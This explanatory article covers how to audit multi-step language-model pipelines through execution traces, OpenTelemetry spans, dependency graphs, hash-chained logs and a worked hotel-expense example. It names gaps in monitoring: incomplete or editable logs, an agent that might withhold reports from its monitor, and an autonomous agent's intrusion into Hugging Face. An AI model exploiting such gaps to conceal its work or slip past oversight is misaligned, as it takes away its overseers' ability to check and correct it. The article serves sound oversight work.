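# Auditing multi-step language-model pipelines: execution traces, dependency records and evidence of influence

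## What a multi-step pipeline does and what an auditor wants to know

A multi-step language-model pipeline runs a language model several times to produce one answer, feeding the results of some steps into others. It usually also does database lookups, calculations or searches between these runs. Companies build such pipelines to write software, answer customers and decide routine cases. Auditing one means working out from its records what it did and whether its answer should stand. The person doing this, the overseer, may be the developer, an outside auditor, an investigator or a regulator.

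Two kinds of record can help an auditor. An execution trace shows which steps ran, in what order and with what inputs, outputs and settings. A dependency record shows which intermediate results were used to produce which others. Both are easy to overinterpret, and understanding why requires knowing fairly exactly what the steps are.

### A single call

A language model is a program that continues text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software assembles a text prompt and converts it into tokens, which are whole numbers standing for words or pieces of words. The model produces further tokens one at a time, and software turns them back into text. One pass from prompt to response is a model call. The same prompt can yield different responses because the software normally draws each new token at random from the more likely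 candidates.

Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens that one call can hold, including both prompt and response. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* compares it to working memory and gives sizes of up to a million tokens. Accuracy and recall degrade as the window fills, according to the same page, so a model can fail to use a fact that is in its window.

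The prompt contains much more than the user's question. When someone asks Codex to add a diagram to a file, that request comes last, after a system message, tool definitions, general instructions, a note on permissions and a description of the local environment. Most of this text hardly changes between requests. An auditor tracing where a model got a fact has to check this text as well as the results of earlier steps.

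A model can write a request for a tool call, for instance to list the files in a folder, but it cannot run the call itself. Ordinary software, called the harness, carries out the request, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and the model together. It also distinguishes the transcript of a run from the outcome. A flight-booking system's transcript may end with a message that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

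In Codex, each request to the model contains the whole conversation so far, including earlier tool calls and their results. Nothing else carries over between calls. This helps an auditor, because everything the model had to work with on a given call, apart from its training, was in that request or came from the provider's server, which assembles the final prompt and adds the system message.

### Chains, trees, graphs and agents

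A step in a pipeline is called an operation. It is a model call, a tool call or a piece of code that takes inputs and returns outputs. *Framework of Thoughts* (Fricke, Malberg and Groh, 2026) uses the word in this sense, and uses "thought" for any unit of information that operations take in or return. Other writers use "thought" more narrowly. *Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts* (Besta, Memedi and colleagues, 2024) reports that it means a single sentence of reasoning in one scheme, a partial solution or a plan in another, and a set of documents in a third. The broad sense is the useful one for auditing, provided it is limited to intermediate outputs, which one operation produces and a later operation may receive. A number from a calculator counts as a thought, and so does a personnel file returned by a lookup.

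In a chain, each operation works on the output of the one before it. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* gives the example of a model call that writes an outline, a check that the outline meets certain criteria, and another call that writes the document from the outline.

In Tree of Thoughts, one operation proposes several next steps, another scores them, and code discards the weak ones. Fricke and colleagues illustrate it with the Game of 24, a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to make 24. Starting from 1, 2, 3 and 4, the model might propose 1 + 2 = 3, which leaves 3, 3 and 4, or 2 × 3 = 6, which leaves 1, 4 and 6. Further model calls rate each proposal as sure, likely or impossible to reach 24. Code converts the ratings to numbers and keeps the best few proposals, and the cycle repeats until one number remains. One surviving branch ends in (4 × (2 × 3)) ÷ 1 = 24.

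In a graph, a thought can have several parents. *Graph of Thoughts* (Besta, Blach and colleagues, 2023) uses sorting as its main case: split a long list, sort the pieces separately, then merge them, so that each merged list descends from shorter ones. The paper reports 62% better sorting than with a tree, at more than 31% lower cost, on the models of that time. Its diagrams have an arrow from one thought to another when the prompt explicitly instructed the model to use the first in generating the second. An auditor looking at any such diagram should remember that the arrows describe the prompt.

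A programmer can lay out all of these structures in advance, but doesn't have to. Anthropic calls a system a "workflow" if it runs models and tools along predefined code paths, and an "agent" if the model directs its own process and tool use. Codex is an agent in this sense. The model's output determines whether another tool call follows and which one, and this can repeat hundreds of times. The loop stops when the model writes a message to the user instead of a tool request.

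*From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) places fixed pipelines and free-running agents on one scale, according to whether their structure is set before deployment, at the start of a run, or during the run. A branch that a programmer wrote beforehand, such as "if retrieval fails, retry once", is still part of a fixed structure, but a checking step added because of what happened during the run is not. The paper therefore distinguishes the reusable template, the structure that a particular run used, and the trace of what happened in that run. An auditor can learn much about a fixed pipeline from its template alone, because the template limits what could have happened. An agent's template may be little more than a list of tools and a loop, so nearly everything of interest is in the record of the run.

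Agents also make it harder to tell which step received what. The harness resends the history with each call, so almost every earlier output goes into every later call. When the history grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, including an encrypted block that represents the original conversation. Later calls then depend on this condensed history, part of which an outside reader cannot inspect.

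### Reasoning inside a call

The thoughts described so far pass through a harness, which receives them from one operation and places them in the input of another. A model can also write out intermediate steps within a single response, before its answer. This text is called the chain of thought. Besta, Memedi and colleagues distinguish the two cases by whether a structure of reasoning lies inside one prompt or reply or spans several. The difference matters to an auditor because the harness can log, withhold or replace a thought that passes between calls. It doesn't have this control over a sentence in the middle of a chain of thought, because the model has already built on that sentence by the time the response arrives.

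The harness often has no access to the model's raw reasoning. In the Claude models that Anthropic's *Thinking* describes, the reasoning comes in a separate block before the answer, and no setting gives developers the raw text. They can request a summary written by a different model, but recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, return the block with an empty text field by default. Faithfulness is the question of whether readable reasoning matches what produced the answer, and testing it requires separate methods.

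A chain of thought from one call can enter a later call through a harness that cannot read it. Each block carries an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, and the harness must send that copy back unchanged when it returns a tool result. Bolin's examples show that OpenAI's system does something similar, with a readable summary alongside encrypted content. By default, Anthropic's newer Opus and Sonnet models keep blocks from earlier turns in the context, while older ones drop them. For some accounts, Anthropic's API also returns an error if anyone has modified the system prompt, tools or messages that precede such a block, unless the developer drops the block. Anyone who wants to alter one step of a recorded run and continue from there will have to account for this check.

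### A hotel claim

An invented example shows the difficulty an auditor faces. An employee claims 540 euros for three nights in a hotel, and a pipeline of eight operations decides the claim.

| Operation | Kind | Receives | Returns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | tool call | the claim | t1: the travel policy, limit 180 euros a night |
| o2 | code | the claim | t2: the claimed rate, 180 euros a night |
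| o3 | tool call | the claimant's name | t3: the claimant's file, which lists a senior manager |
| o4 | model call | t1, t2, t3, the claim with its receipt, standing instructions | t4: a draft that approves the claim |
| o5 | model call | the same as o4 | t5: a draft that refuses it because the receipt is not itemised |
| o6 | model call | t4, t5 | t6: a score of 8 for t4 and 5 for t5 |
| o7 | code | t4, t5, t6 | t4, the draft with the higher score |
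| o8 | model call | t4 alone | t7: the answer, approved |

This is a fixed workflow, and its thoughts form a graph because each draft has three parents. The two drafting calls receive identical inputs but reach opposite conclusions. This is not unusual, given how models generate text, and it is a common reason to request more than one draft.

The drafting calls, o4 and o5, each receive the limit of 180 euros twice, once from the lookup and once from their standing instructions, which predate the claim. Both also receive the claimant's file, although the nightly limit doesn't depend on rank. The call that writes the final answer, o8, doesn't receive the refusal, the scores or the file. Suppose o8's answer to the employee is that the claim succeeds because the rate is within the limit.

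### Four questions about the claim

The decision looks right, since 540 divided by three is 180, which is the limit. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, argues that checking only the final answer is not enough, because even a correct answer does not show which evidence supported it or whether the steps were justified. The survey calls for a framework that distinguishes what happened, what influenced the outcome and what evidence supports it. The hotel claim raises all three kinds of question.

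An auditor wants to know whether the pipeline looked up the policy. The answer cites the limit, but a draft could have taken the figure from the standing instructions, so the citation doesn't prove that the lookup happened. The auditor needs a record showing that o1 ran and what it returned.

An auditor wants to know whether the harness passed t3 to the drafting calls, because a system can fetch a file and never use it, or fetch it for an unrelated purpose. The evidence must show how the steps were connected, in particular what o4 and o5 received.

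Ordinary testing already covers matters like these. In Anthropic's sketch of a test for a customer-service agent that handles refunds, code checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to 100 or less and sent a confirmation. Another check confirms that the system's final state shows the refund as processed, and a model judges whether the reply is based on what the policy lookup returned. These checks are useful, but none would catch an agent that gave some customers more generous refunds than others with the same case.

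That worry leads to the auditor's next question, whether the claimant's seniority swayed the decision. A thought influenced an outcome if the outcome, or its probability, would have differed had the thought been absent or different. The auditor therefore needs to know what the pipeline would have done with the same claim from a trainee, or with no file at all. Seniority might have pushed o4 towards approval. It might also have had an effect later, if t4 mentioned it and the scoring call gave the draft a higher mark for that reason. Identical inputs have already produced one approval and one refusal, so the auditor also has to ask whether seniority changed the probability of approval. Evidence on that has to include a comparison with runs that did not take place.

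An auditor may want to know whether the reasons in the answer justify the approval. A thought supports a claim if its content gives good reason to believe the claim, whether or not the model relied on it. Wang and colleagues stress that a tool output can influence a decision without justifying it, and that a false item in a system's memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. In the hotel case, the limit is a good reason to approve only if the claim meets every other condition in the policy, and t5 mentions a possible one, an itemised receipt. Someone would have to read the whole policy to see whether it requires one. A clerk with the policy and the receipt could do that without knowing that a pipeline had been involved.

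## The execution trace: a record of what was run

An execution trace recorded during the run can show whether o1 looked up the travel policy. The harness normally writes the trace as a series of log entries, but a formal definition makes it easier to see what those entries should contain and what they tend to leave out.

### The execution graph

Fricke and colleagues represent a run as an execution graph. At step i of the run, the graph is

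Gᵢ = (Oᵢ, Eᵢ, sourceᵢ, targetᵢ, πᵢ)

Oᵢ is the set of operations and Eᵢ is the set of connections between them. For each connection, the source map gives the operation that sends a thought, the target map gives the operation that receives it, and the map πᵢ gives the thought itself. If the source operation has not run yet, πᵢ gives ⊥, meaning "no thought".

Excluding inputs that come straight from the claim, the hotel pipeline has eight operations and twelve connections. One connection has o7 as its source, o8 as its target and t4 as its thought. Two others also carry t4, from o4 to the scoring call o6 and from o4 to the selecting code o7. The graph can distinguish these three deliveries because it attaches thoughts to connections rather than operations. An operation can also send different thoughts to different receivers.

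The definition doesn't include times, model names or settings, so a usable trace has to add them. It also doesn't include text that arrives outside a connection, so the standing instructions of the drafting calls, which also state the limit, appear in the graph only if someone treats them as the output of an operation.

The step index i is needed because operations can rewrite the graph. In Framework of Thoughts, an operation takes thoughts and the current graph and returns new thoughts and a possibly different graph, so Gᵢ becomes Gᵢ₊₁. This lets a program add steps based on earlier results, but two operations running in parallel could make conflicting changes. The framework therefore doesn't let an operation alter the operations it depends on, which have already run, and lets it add or remove later operations only where every path to them passes through it.

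These rules keep finished work in the graph but allow planned work to be removed. Suppose the hotel pipeline's plan included a second reading of the chosen draft between o7 and o8. The code in o7 could remove that step and connect o7 directly to o8. The final graph would then look the same as if the second reading had never been planned, though an earlier Gᵢ would still contain it. An auditor of a pipeline that rewrites itself therefore needs the whole sequence of graphs or a log of the changes.

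The graph can include planned operations because a connection can exist before its thought does. If a run stops halfway, the auditor can therefore see which check was due next, but an operation's presence in the graph is not evidence that it ran. The final graph also may not show the order of events. The framework usually waits for all of an operation's inputs before starting it, but operations that need only some of their inputs can start earlier. If o6 were such an operation, it could score t4 before t5 arrived, and the final graph would still have both drafts on connections leading into o6. The graph from the step at which o6 started would show that t5 was missing.

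*Graph of Thoughts*, by Besta and colleagues, keeps the plan and the progress of a run in separate structures. The user builds the plan, called the Graph of Operations, before the run, and it stays fixed. It sets out the operations, their order and their dependencies. The Graph Reasoning State changes throughout the run and holds the operations executed so far and the thoughts produced, with their validity and scores. An auditor with both can check whether a run followed its plan. Framework of Thoughts has no fixed plan to compare the run with unless someone saves the starting graph.

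The Graph Reasoning State, which Besta and colleagues describe as a history of thoughts, is an incomplete record. Refining a thought changes its content in place, so the earlier wording is lost unless it was logged elsewhere. Users can also delete unpromising thoughts to save space in the context window. And the state holds only what a parser extracted from each model reply, which may be much less than the full reply. If o6 answered with a score of 8 and a remark about the claimant's rank, a parser looking for a number would keep the score and drop the remark.

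### Traces and spans

Working systems often write their traces in a format from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets standards for recording what software does. In OpenTelemetry, a trace covers one request from start to finish and consists of spans. Each span records one piece of work, with a name, start and end times, and a set of labelled fields. A span can have a parent span, which normally means that the parent's work started the child's. It can also have links, which connect it to spans in the same trace or a different one without making them parent and child.

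OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI standardise field names so that different monitoring tools can read them. Support for the general OpenTelemetry format is spreading. According to *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026), Anthropic added trace export to its Claude Platform as a public beta in October 2026.

The conventions are unfinished. They now have their own repository, where everything still had the status "Development" on 4 December, according to *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026). Wang (2026) dates the move to June and found no official release there by 21 August. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, 1.40 added cached tokens and 1.41 added reasoning tokens (Greptime, 2026). Older logging software keeps its old field names by default. An auditor comparing runs from different months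 therefore needs to know which version each run used, because a missing field may not have existed yet.

For every model call, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires only the kind of operation and the provider. It requires other fields under certain conditions, such as an error code if the call failed. It recommends recording the sampling settings, the model that answered, the reason it stopped and the token counts. A later version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds a span for a whole workflow, which suits the hotel pipeline. The pipeline's trace might look like this, with invented times and token counts.

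| Span | Parent | Name | Start (s) | End (s) | Other fields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s0 | none | invoke_workflow hotel_claim | 0.0 | 7.4 | |
| o1 | s0 | execute_tool policy_lookup | 0.1 | 0.4 | |
| o2 | s0 | claimed_rate | 0.1 | 0.1 | |
| o3 | s0 | execute_tool staff_file | 0.1 | 0.5 | |
| o4 | s0 | chat model-a | 0.6 | 4.0 | temperature 1; 2,310 tokens in, 240 out |
| o5 | s0 | chat model-a | 0.6 | 4.4 | temperature 1; 2,310 tokens in, 265 out |
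| o6 | s0 | chat model-a | 4.5 | 5.6 | temperature 0; 620 tokens in, 12 out |
| o7 | s0 | pick_draft | 5.6 | 5.6 | |
| o8 | s0 | chat model-a | 5.7 | 7.3 | temperature 0; 330 tokens in, 90 out |

Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, with 0 being the least random setting. The trace includes spans for o2 and o7 only because a developer added them. Both are ordinary code, and the generative-AI conventions have no entry for ordinary code. Without those spans, the trace would lack the step that picked the approval over the refusal.

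### Why nesting and timing are not data flow

Every operation in the table has the same parent, because one program started them all. The parent column doesn't show that the policy went from o1 to o4. If the developer had put the policy lookup inside a drafting routine, o1's span would be a child of that routine's span, and the data would flow from child to parent. Nesting depends on which piece of software started which, and developers arrange that for their own convenience.

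Timing is a poor guide for a similar reason. The staff lookup o3 ended more than five seconds before o8 began, but o8 never received the claimant's file. What timing can do is rule connections out. The refusing draft t5 did not exist until 4.4 seconds into the run, by which time o4 had finished, so o4 cannot have used it. (This assumes that the clocks agree, which takes some care when the operations run on different machines.)

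A developer could add links from o4 to o1, o2 and o3 to record where its inputs came from. But the conventions for model-call spans don't define a link with that meaning, so the auditor would need to know what the developer intended. When a model requests a tool itself, a trace that includes message content offers a better clue, because the request's identifier can appear again in the tool's span and beside the result in the next prompt. The hotel pipeline has no such identifier because its lookups start from code. A dependency record is meant to record these connections directly. The reasoning graph of Fricke and colleagues and PROV, a standard from the web-standards body W3C, provide formats for it.

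Another approach uses a model to identify the connections between entries. In *Graph of Trace* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a research agent reports each finished subtask to a monitor, a separate model that writes the entry and infers which earlier entries it depends on. Five experts checked the resulting graphs for seven research tasks and judged 101 of 103 entries and 120 of 125 connections correct. They rated the graphs 4.29 out of 5 for usability, compared with 2.51 for the raw dialogues, logs and code.

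Those are good figures for a tool that helps people follow an agent's work, but the errors would matter in an audit. After long runs, the monitor sometimes attached a new branch of work to the last entry of the previous branch, which made independent work look sequential. It also left some experiments unconnected to the final report that summarised them. If the total of 125 counts only connections that the graphs contained, missing connections like these would not lower the score. The software rejects loops and entries whose parent doesn't exist, but it accepts an entry with a plausible but wrong parent. The whole record also depends on the agent reporting its own work. Gao and colleagues found that the agent usually made up for missed reports later, so entries were late rather than lost. That makes forgetfulness less of a concern, but an agent with a reason to conceal its work might never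 report it.

### What a trace needs to hold

The trace in the table contains no prompts, replies, tool arguments or tool results. The conventions exclude this content by default because it is bulky and often private. An auditor could establish from it that o1 ran and ended without an error, but not that o1 returned a limit of 180 euros.

Someone returning to the claim a year later would need much more. The table below lists the main items and how OpenTelemetry's conventions treat them.

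| Item | Treatment in the conventions |
| --- | --- |
| The exact prompt, after any truncation or summarising | optional, off by default |
| The model's full reply, before parsing | optional, off by default |
| Tool arguments and results | optional, off by default |
| The model that answered, as well as the one requested | recommended, where available |
| Sampling settings, and the seed if the request has one | recommended; the seed is compulsory |
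| The version of the agent or harness | a field for the agent's version, if the application supplies one |
| Failed attempts and retries | one span for the call and its automatic retries |
| Discarded drafts and branches | ordinary spans, if the logging software keeps them |
| Reused results, with the run they came from | fields for the provider's prompt cache only |

The exact prompt is the hardest of these to get right. Suppose the travel policy is forty pages long and the harness cuts every document to its first few pages. The log of o1 holds the full policy, and the execution graph shows t1 going to o4. But if the rule about itemised receipts is on page 30, o4 never received it. Summarising causes the same problem, as when Codex condenses a long history. The trace therefore needs to record what the harness sent to each operation as well as what each operation returned.

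The log may also keep only part of a long prompt that the model received in full, because the conventions let users filter or shorten recorded messages and monitoring services limit the size of a field. Developers can also install a function that alters messages before the software records them, for example to remove personal details. In the hotel case, such a function might well remove the claimant's rank, which is what the auditor wants to trace.

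Token counts give a rough check on both kinds of error. The 2,310 input tokens of o4 cannot include a forty-page policy, so an auditor who finds the full policy in the log of o1 can tell that something shortened it before o4. This check is reliable only if the count includes every input token. Providers keep recently processed prompt text in a cache, and Holloran notes that Anthropic's input count excludes tokens from this cache, while OpenAI's includes them. Under the conventions, the recorded count should be the total, so logging software that copies Anthropic's figure directly will make a long prompt look short when much of it is cached.

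The model name in a request may not identify the exact version that responds. A request for "gpt-4" might be answered by "gpt-4-0613", and the conventions have separate fields for the two names. The provider field is less reliable because it holds the logging software's best guess, which can be wrong if a request goes through an intermediary that hosts other companies' models. Sampling settings can differ between steps of the same pipeline. When Fricke and colleagues had models merge legal documents, they used a temperature of 1 for writing and 0 for scoring. Reusing a recorded seed, a number that fixes the random draws, makes the same response more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

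A trace can easily omit retries. Under the conventions, one span should cover a call together with its automatic retries, so it records how long the user waited but not the individual attempts. This hardly matters for an audit if the provider refused the first request because its servers were busy. It matters much more if the harness received a complete reply, rejected it and asked again. If a pipeline repeated o4 until it returned an approval, and one span covered all the attempts, the trace would look just like that of a pipeline that approved the claim at once.

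For the same reason, the trace should include discarded branches. Without t5, the hotel claim looks like an easy approval. In search procedures, most of the work goes into branches that are later discarded. At the original settings that Fricke and colleagues list for the Game of 24, each proposing call asks for eight next steps, and the code keeps the best five after each of the first two rounds. Those rounds produce up to 48 proposals, of which 38 are discarded. The program also rates every proposal three times. An auditor needs those ratings to find out why a good option was rejected, and they don't appear in the final answer.

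### Results that come from an earlier run

A cache saves the result of an operation so the program can reuse it when the same operation is called again with the same input. Framework of Thoughts has a process cache, which lasts for a single problem, and a persistent cache, which keeps results across problems.

On the Game of 24, using GPT-4o, Fricke and colleagues measured an average cost per puzzle of 29.6 US cents without a cache, 25.1 cents with the process cache and 16.1 cents with the persistent cache, which is 54% of the uncached cost. The 9-cent difference between the two caches came from reusing results from other puzzles, and is about 30% of the uncached cost. Different puzzles can lead to the same position. The move 2 × 3 in the earlier example leaves 1, 4 and 6, and a player who starts with 1, 2, 4 and 4 can reach the same three numbers by adding 2 and 4. Once the program has rated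 that position in one puzzle, it can reuse the rating in the other. On a sorting task, caching saved nothing.

When outputs are cached, a thought in today's run may come from a model call made last month. If the trace covers only today, the auditor finds an output with no recorded call, or an entry for a call that took no time and used no tokens. The logged settings may also be wrong, because the model may have changed since that call. A useful entry for a cache hit would identify the original run and span, and a link between traces is a natural way to do that.

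Caching can also defeat the purpose of running an operation twice. The pipeline includes both o4 and o5 to get two attempts at the same draft. A cache keyed only on the operation and its input would give o5 a copy of t4. The scoring call would then compare a draft with itself, and the records would contain two approvals although the model had written only one. If the policy lookup is cached, the trace could correctly show that o1 ran and returned a limit of 180 euros, even if the company had changed the limit the week before.

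The provider's prompt cache, by contrast, saves the provider from reprocessing the same opening text, but the model still generates a fresh response. The cached-token fields in the conventions refer to this kind of cache, so an auditor can't use them to find reused thoughts.

### What a trace proves

An accurate trace that includes its content can prove that a check ran, that a tool received certain arguments and returned a certain result, or that a model call received a certain prompt. For the hotel claim, it would show that o1 returned a limit of 180 euros before drafting began and that o4's prompt included the claimant's file. It would not show whether the file affected o4's output.

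Each of these findings depends on only a few entries being genuine. Findings about what did *not* happen are harder to support because they depend on the trace being complete. If the trace had no span for o3, the pipeline might not have opened the staff file. It might also have opened the file, with the span missing because nobody set up logging for that tool, the software dropped the span, or someone deleted it afterwards.

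Missing records often have innocent explanations. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) explains that, for each new software framework, engineers have to find places in the code to attach the logging, match the framework's operations to the conventions, test the result and keep it working as the framework changes. When application code runs tools directly, as it often does, the developer may have to add the spans by hand. Many systems also keep only a sample of their traces to save money, so a whole run can be missing.

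Incomplete logs have already hindered an investigation. In July 2026 an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and took roughly 17,600 actions over five days. Brian Kuan says in *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) that the company reported it was impractical to reconstruct the actions by hand and that it could retrieve only some of the agent's logs. Reading through all the actions at one a minute would take about twelve days without a break.

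### Hash chains and signatures

The other threat to a trace is deliberate editing, usually by the people with the most to lose from what the trace shows. The company that runs a pipeline normally also holds its logs. Tamper-evident logging lets other people detect that an entry was changed, but it does not prevent the change.

The usual method relies on a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from some data. The same data always gives the same hash, and in practice nobody can find different data that matches it. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If rₖ is the content of entry k, and H is the function that computes hashes, then

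hₖ = H(rₖ, hₖ₋₁)

If someone changes the third entry in the hotel trace to hide the staff lookup, its hash will no longer match the hash in the fourth entry. Anyone can detect the change by recomputing the chain.

Kuan's software, halo-record, applies this method to AI agents. It writes one line for each tool call, model call, data access or approval, and can import OpenTelemetry spans. Checking the file requires no key and no permission from the company that made it. According to Zorz, a chain that the operator holds proves that nobody altered or reordered an entry after it was written, but not that the record is complete, because the operator could delete a day's entries and recompute the chain.

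An operator who can rebuild the hash chain after deleting an entry can also rebuild it after altering one. To hide the staff lookup, the operator would change the third entry and recompute the hashes of every later one, which takes a fraction of a second. On its own, a chain protects only against accidents and against people who can edit some of the file but not all of it.

The remedy is a witness that stores the number of entries and the latest hash at intervals. The witness must be outside the operator's control to be of any use to a customer. Once it has stored these values, the operator cannot change, remove or reorder any of the entries they cover without producing a chain that does not match the stored values. Newer entries are unprotected until the witness next stores the values, so if it does so once a day, the operator has up to a day to rewrite them.

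Halo-record keeps hashes of the arguments and a redacted summary, not the arguments themselves. This helps protect privacy but leaves the auditor dependent on someone else's copy. If the company still has the text that o1 returned, the auditor can confirm that it is the right text by computing its hash and comparing it with the recorded one. The auditor cannot recover deleted text from the hash.

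A digital signature adds evidence of who vouched for an entry. The signer uses a secret key to compute a signature from the entry, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An outsider who breaks into the log store but not the key store cannot forge a signed entry. The operator has the key, so it can sign a false entry or a new version of an old one. A new version could go undetected unless a witness or a customer already holds the original.

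Neither method can detect an entry that was false when it was written. A harness could log a policy lookup that never took place, then chain, sign and witness the entry correctly. The best protection is a record kept by someone else. If the policy database has its own access log, an operator who invented the lookup would have to alter that log too, and it may belong to a different company. For model calls, the conventions recommend recording the identifier that the model provider gives each response, which the provider could look up if it has kept its records.

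## The dependency record: which thoughts were passed to which

An auditor can follow the claimant's file through the hotel pipeline by reading the execution trace one connection at a time. This is manageable for eight operations but very tedious for eight hundred. A dependency record is easier to follow because it leaves out most of the execution details. It shows the thoughts, with an arrow from one to another if the first was an input to the second.

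### The reasoning graph

Fricke and colleagues call this record the reasoning graph. At step i of a run, it is

Gᵢᴿ = (Tᵢ, Eᵢᴿ, rᵢ)

Tᵢ is the set of thoughts that operations have produced so far. Eᵢᴿ is the set of dependencies, each an ordered pair of thoughts, and rᵢ maps each thought to the operation that generated it. Unlike the execution graph, the reasoning graph covers only operations that have finished.

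Fricke and colleagues formally define a dependency as a thought that "may have influenced" another, but elsewhere they write that the graph describes which thoughts influenced which others. The cautious wording is accurate, because the definition doesn't require a test of whether one thought affected the other.

An arrow in the graphs of Besta and colleagues is narrower, since it records only what the model was instructed to use. Suppose o4's instructions are to compare the claimed rate with the policy, and the harness attaches the staff file to every prompt without comment. The draft t4 would then have arrows from the policy t1 and the rate t2, but none from the staff file t3. The graph would omit the arrow that matters most to an auditor worried about seniority. For an audit, it is safer to draw an arrow from every thought the harness supplied, regardless of the instructions.

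Fricke and colleagues give no rule for deciding which pairs of thoughts belong in Eᵢᴿ. The natural reconstruction is that u depends on t if some operation received t as an input and returned u as an output.

### The graph of the hotel claim

Applying this rule to the trace of the hotel claim, one operation at a time, gives the following.

| Operation | Thoughts received | New thought | Dependencies added |
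| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | none | t1, the policy | none |
| o2 | none | t2, the claimed rate | none |
| o3 | none | t3, the staff file | none |
| o4 | t1, t2, t3 | t4, the approval | t1 → t4, t2 → t4, t3 → t4 |
| o5 | t1, t2, t3 | t5, the refusal | t1 → t5, t2 → t5, t3 → t5 |
| o6 | t4, t5 | t6, the scores | t4 → t6, t5 → t6 |
| o7 | t4, t5, t6 | none, it returns t4 | none |
| o8 | t4 | t7, the answer | t4 → t7 |

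The result has seven thoughts and nine arrows. The claim and the standing instructions are missing, as they are from the execution graph, because no operation in the pipeline produced them. Tᵢ includes only thoughts that some connection carries, so t7, the answer, belongs in it only if the execution graph also has a connection from o8 to whatever sends the employee the decision. An output that no operation was due to receive would be missing for the same reason.

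Applied literally to o7, the rule would make t4 depend on t5 and t6, because o7 received all three thoughts and returned t4. But o6 made the scores from t4, so the graph would show the scores feeding into the draft that o6 had already scored. To avoid this, the table includes only new thoughts, so o7 adds nothing to the graph.

Alternatively, o7's output can have its own identifier, t4′, although it has the same words as t4. Then o7 adds the arrows t4 → t4′, t5 → t4′ and t6 → t4′, and the last arrow runs from t4′ to t7. This graph has twelve arrows and no loop.

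Separate identifiers also keep identical outputs distinct. If Tᵢ is a set of texts, identical outputs merge into one, because a set can't contain the same item twice. This will happen often with short outputs such as a score or the word "approved". If o4 and o5 had produced the same approval, the set would contain only one text, and rᵢ could link it to only one of the two calls. The auditor would not see that the model had produced the same conclusion twice.

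### What the graph leaves out

Fricke and colleagues note that the reasoning graph doesn't record which operations decided that one thought should depend on another. An auditor can look up rᵢ and find that o4 produced t4, but o4 didn't select its own inputs. In the hotel pipeline, a programmer decided to give the drafting calls the staff file. In an agent, an earlier model call might have requested it, which would probably interest an investigator more.

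The graph also leaves out most of the order of events. A thought must exist before an operation can use it, so t1 came before t4, but the arrows don't show whether o4 ran before or after o5. Failed operations don't appear in the graph because they produced no thought.

As a result, very different runs can have the same graph. In one run, the hotel pipeline works as described. In another, the staff lookup fails twice before it succeeds, and o7 contains different code, which sends on whichever draft approves the claim. This o7 never receives the scores, which go only to a program that files them. If the model writes the same drafts and scores in both runs, the runs have the same seven thoughts and nine arrows, although the second pipeline would have approved the claim whatever the scores were. The execution graphs differ, because the second has no connection from o6 to o7. The twelve-arrow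 version of the reasoning graph would differ too, because it would lose the arrow from t6 to t4′. Neither version of the reasoning graph shows the failed lookups.

### Volume and selection influence

Besta and colleagues define the volume of a thought as the number of earlier model thoughts that have a path of arrows leading to it, and describe these as the thoughts that could have had an impact on it. They treat a large volume as an advantage because the final answer can then draw on more of the work, but a large volume also gives an auditor more to check. In a tree of N thoughts where each thought has k successors, a thought at the end of a branch has a volume of only about log N to the base k. If the branches merge again, the final thought can have a volume of about N without a much longer path.

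In the nine-arrow graph of the hotel claim, the paths to t7 start from t1, t2, t3 and t4, so its volume is 4. In the twelve-arrow graph, t5 and t6 also lead to t7, and the volume is 6 if t4 and its copy count as one thought. (Besta and colleagues count only what a model wrote. That would leave out the two lookups and the claimed rate, and the figures would be 1 and 3.)

The difference comes from thoughts whose text never reached the final call. The last operation, o8, received neither the refusal nor the scores, but both helped determine which draft it received. If the refusal had been more persuasive, it might have scored 9, and o7 would have passed it on instead. This is selection influence, in which a thought affects the outcome through a score or choice that decides which thoughts go forward, although its own text does not.

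Graphs of thoughts can easily omit scoring and ranking. In the formal model of Besta and colleagues, the functions that score and rank thoughts are separate from the graph and add no arrows to it. The scoring function can take the whole graph as input, because a thought's score may be relative to the other thoughts. Something similar could happen in o6, which takes both drafts as input, so a badly argued refusal might raise the approval's score.

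In a search procedure, selection can account for nearly all of a thought's dependencies on earlier thoughts. At the settings mentioned earlier, the text of a third-round move in the Game of 24 descends from two earlier moves, one in each previous round. But those two were among the moves the program kept from up to 48 proposals, each with three ratings, so up to 192 thoughts (48 proposals and 144 ratings) could have affected which position the third round started from. The call that proposes the third-round move receives the remaining numbers but none of the ratings. Following text alone therefore won't show an auditor why the program never tried a promising line.

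Both counts are useful if the auditor keeps them separate. The smaller count covers the thoughts whose content could have reached the answer, perhaps reworded. An auditor tracing the source of a false statement in the answer should start with those thoughts. To find the cause of a decision, the auditor should examine the thoughts in the larger count.

### W3C PROV

The PROV standard makes some of these distinctions explicit. People use it to describe the origin of many kinds of things, including data files, web pages and paintings. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), which defines its data model, calls such things entities. An activity is something that happens over a period of time and acts on entities. In the hotel pipeline, the thoughts are entities and the operations are activities. Three relations matter most here:

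- used(o4, t3) records that the drafting call used the staff file.
- wasGeneratedBy(t4, o4) records that the drafting call produced the approval.
- wasDerivedFrom(t4, t3) records that the approval was made from the file.

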